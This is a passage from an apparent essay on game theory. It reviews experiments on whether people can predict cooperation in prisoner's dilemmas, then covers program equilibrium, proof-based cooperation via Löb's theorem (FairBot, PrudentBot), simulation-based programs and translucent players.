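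Frank and colleagues kept the choices secret in games of this kind by adding a random amount to each student's total payment. Nobody could work out from the money how anyone else had played, so a student who broke a promise had no reason to fear being caught.

The students cooperated in 74 per cent of their decisions and defected in the other 26 per cent. Of the people whom others expected to cooperate, 81 per cent did. Of the people whom others expected to defect, 57 per cent defected, more than twice the overall rate.

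These results are impressive, but they don't meet Gauthier's condition. They imply that the students correctly identified a cooperator about 89 per cent of the time but mistook a defector for a cooperator about 60 per cent of the time. If their judgements are independent, two cooperators recognise each other 79 per cent of the time, so *p*/*q* is about 1.3. The payoffs are in the same proportions as in the example above, with *u*′ = 1/3 and *u*″ = 2/3. With 74 per cent cooperators, *p*/*q* would have to be above 2.35, so exploiters would do better than cooperators at this level of accuracy.

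Later experiments have mostly found that people predict who will cooperate better than chance, but often not by much. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three experiments and combined the results with those of Frank and colleagues' experiment and two others. In one of their three, the students did no better than chance. Across all six, the odds that a student predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high when the partner was a cooperator as when the partner was a defector. If people are better than chance at recognising cooperators, *p*/*q* is lower than this odds ratio, so on this estimate it can't reach three. The true average could be higher, since the margin of error runs from 1.34 to 3.57. Sparks and colleagues also left out people who openly said they would defect. Partners always believed these people, so including them would make predictions look more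 accurate.

It may matter whether people know about the game before they talk. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes without knowing that a prisoner's dilemma would follow. The students cooperated in two-thirds of their later decisions, but they couldn't predict one another's choices better than chance. Crossing the arms, leaning back and touching the face or hands, which another team had linked to selfish play, didn't predict defection either. People who don't know about a game can't yet intend to defect in it. Frank and colleagues' students may have been reading intentions, whereas Manson and colleagues' students could judge only one another's general character.

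People can also expect too little cooperation or too much. In *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, people who saw players for a few seconds at most expected 59 per cent of them to cooperate in the first round, but 75 per cent did. The students in Sparks and colleagues' study expected too much cooperation. People who are too suspicious turn away other cooperators, which lowers *p*, while people who are too trusting raise *q*.

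### Do people act on what they read?

For Gauthier's argument to work, people must act on their judgements as well as make them. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) varied what pairs of people could do before playing a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs again in the same proportions. When players chose before meeting, 21 per cent cooperated. A silent ten-second meeting made little difference. After two minutes of conversation in which they could not say anything about their choice that might turn out to be a lie, 43 per cent cooperated. After two minutes of unrestricted conversation, 77 per cent did, and most of those who promised to cooperate kept their word.

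He and colleagues estimate that people's ability to judge their partners accounts for about 74 per cent of the increase, and the binding effect of promises for the rest. So people do seem to respond to a willingness they think they can see in others. But the conversation also seems to have changed the players' own dispositions, which Gauthier's calculation assumes are fixed. Players whom a separate test had classified as selfish cooperated much less than those classified as social when they chose before meeting their partners, but the difference shrank or disappeared when they met first.

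Cooperators can be less likely than defectors to be chosen as partners, which is the reverse of what Gauthier needs. In *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*, Myagkov and Orbell had groups of 14 students play several rounds with assigned partners before letting them choose. In two sets of experiments, students who had never cooperated in the early rounds went unchosen 7 and 8 per cent of the time, while those who had usually cooperated went unchosen 23 and 21 per cent of the time. The students hadn't seen how the others had played, so they had to judge by appearances, and the defectors made a better impression. Only 27 of the 234 students usually cooperated, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

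Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards*, likewise report that people predict one another better than chance, but that selfish players earn more than those who cooperate with cooperators. This is a problem for Robert Frank's theory that moral emotions evolved partly because other people can see them. Frank (2005) replies that economists may attribute unselfish tastes to people only if they can plausibly show that such tastes don't put people at a competitive disadvantage. If selfish players reliably earn more, cooperative tastes would fail this test unless they bring some other advantage.

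Koliofotis (2021), in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, notes that Frank's model leaves out defectors who display the cooperators' sign. Koliofotis suggests that exploiters have not evolved to look trustworthy because the same emotion produces both the cooperation and the visible sign, so evolution can't easily remove one and keep the other. This might explain why a blush is hard to fake, but Myagkov and Orbell's defectors evidently did not need to fake one.

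### Programs that can read each other

People could not deceive one another if they could read each other's minds as a programmer reads code. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz 2004) describes games in which each player submits a computer program that receives the text of the other player's program and then chooses on her behalf. J. V. Howard proposed a similar arrangement for the prisoner's dilemma in 1988.

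Suppose the players face a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs that Frank and colleagues' students faced, and both submit this program: "If the other program's text is the same as mine, cooperate; otherwise, defect." They both cooperate and get 2. A player who submitted anything else would face a program that defects, so she could get at most 1. Neither program ever carries out its instruction to defect, but that instruction makes it unwise to submit a different program.

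Dora would have no reason to carry out her threat once Leo had opened. Players who submit programs don't have this problem, because they make their decisions when they submit the programs and can't reconsider by the time one defects against an exploiter.

Tennenholtz proved that in a two-player game, programs of this kind can support any outcome, including averages produced by randomising, that gives each player at least what the other could not prevent her from getting. These outcomes can be bad as well as good. In one equilibrium of the bakery game, Dora's program fights any program that would open, and Leo's stays out. In another, Leo's program opens whatever hers contains, and hers shares. Being able to read each other's commitments therefore doesn't settle who should give way. If both players are stubborn and submit their programs at the same moment, Leo opens, Dora fights, and both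 do worse than if they had shared.

Requiring identical text is also very fragile. If one player adds a space or writes the same instruction in another language, both programs defect.

### Cooperation by proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues replace the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

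When FairBot meets another FairBot, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This looks circular, and it seems just as consistent for both to find no proof and defect. But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules that out. If a suitable system of proof can show that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. The argument goes as follows:

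1. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. Suppose that S has a proof. Each FairBot will then find a proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate itself. So if S has a proof, S is true.
3. The reasoning in step 2 uses only the text of the two programs, so the system can carry it out for itself.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove S.
5. Both FairBots find the proof, and both cooperate.

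The process doesn't loop forever, because each program looks through possible proofs about the other's text instead of running the other program, and a suitable proof exists. The two texts can be quite different, as long as the system can prove the relevant facts about them.

FairBot cooperates only after proving that the other program will cooperate with it, so no program can exploit it if its proof system proves only truths. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore describe PrudentBot, which also checks that the other program would defect against a program that always defects, even though that game isn't being played. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but exploits the program that cooperates with everyone.

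FairBot may need to search through infinitely many proofs. In *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, Critch (2019) considers versions that stop after searching proofs up to a certain length. He proves a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches and uses it to show that two such programs still cooperate if their limits are high enough. They can do so even though neither can trace everything the other does, because a proof about a long search can be much shorter than the search itself, just as one can show that a chessboard has 64 squares without counting them.

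### Cooperation by simulation

Running the other program is simpler than proving things about it. But if each program runs the other against itself and copies what it does, they never reach a decision, because the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on.

Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust Program Equilibrium*, solves this with a small random chance of stopping. With probability ε, his program cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each new simulation has a chance ε of being the last. If ε is 5 per cent, the chain of simulations averages 20 links and has about a 0.6 per cent chance of continuing past 100. Whenever it stops, the last program cooperates and each program above it copies that move, so the two programs actually playing always cooperate.

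Nobody gains by submitting a different program. Suppose the other player's program cooperates with probability *c*. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*c*, and the other player's average payoff is 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*c*. If ε is below one half, this payoff rises with *c*, up to 2 when her program always cooperates. If her program always defects, she gets only 1 + 2ε, or 1.1 when ε is 5 per cent. She gets the extra 2ε because Oesterheld's program, to avoid running forever, cooperates with probability ε regardless of what the other program does.

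The method is harder to use with more than two players. With three players, each program has to run two others, each of which runs two more. If ε is below one half, the number of simulations tends to grow faster than the random stopping can end them, so they may never finish. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, propose a more general kind of program. They prove that if all the programs can see the same random numbers, and so can stop together, simulation can support the same wide range of outcomes as Tennenholtz's programs. They also prove that simulation can't support all of these outcomes without shared random numbers.

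An agent using the pragmatic version of FDT looks for the same sort of match between its own choices and another's behaviour. But the players in these games don't need FDT. Each player's program affects what the other program does, so a causal decision theorist has good reason to submit a program that cooperates.

### When a change of mind might show

People can't read one another's code, but they sometimes unintentionally reveal what they would do. Gauthier called people "translucent" if others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. Halpern and Pass, in *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013), apply the word to people who think that if they changed their plans, others might notice and change theirs.

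Suppose you are about to play a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs just used. You plan to cooperate, and you are sure that the other player does too. You think that if you switched to defecting, there is a chance α that she would notice in time and defect as well. You get 2 if you cooperate and can expect 3(1 − α) + α = 3 − 2α if you defect, so you should cooperate if α is more than one half. If you are only 80 per cent sure that she plans to cooperate, α has to be more than 62.5 per cent.

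In ordinary game theory, we hold the other player's act fixed when we ask what would happen if you changed yours, so defecting always looks better in the prisoner's dilemma. Halpern and Pass allow the other player's act to change too. They then ask what players might do if everyone is rational in this sense and believes that everyone is. To answer this, they rule out any strategy whose best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other strategy, and repeat this with the strategies that are left. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best result of cooperating is 2 and the worst result of defecting is 1, so cooperation survives.

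This doesn't show that people *will* cooperate, since defection is still a possible outcome. The players' beliefs also don't have to be true. You may cooperate because you think your face would reveal a plan to defect, even if nobody can read it. The other player then benefits from a response she would not have made.

The theory also requires a change of plan to be visible while the other player can still respond. Students in Frank and colleagues' experiment might have feared that their faces would betray them during the half-hour conversation. But once they were alone in separate rooms, a student who had sincerely meant to cooperate could change his mind without anyone noticing. The others could at best have read in his face how he would have chosen during the conversation.
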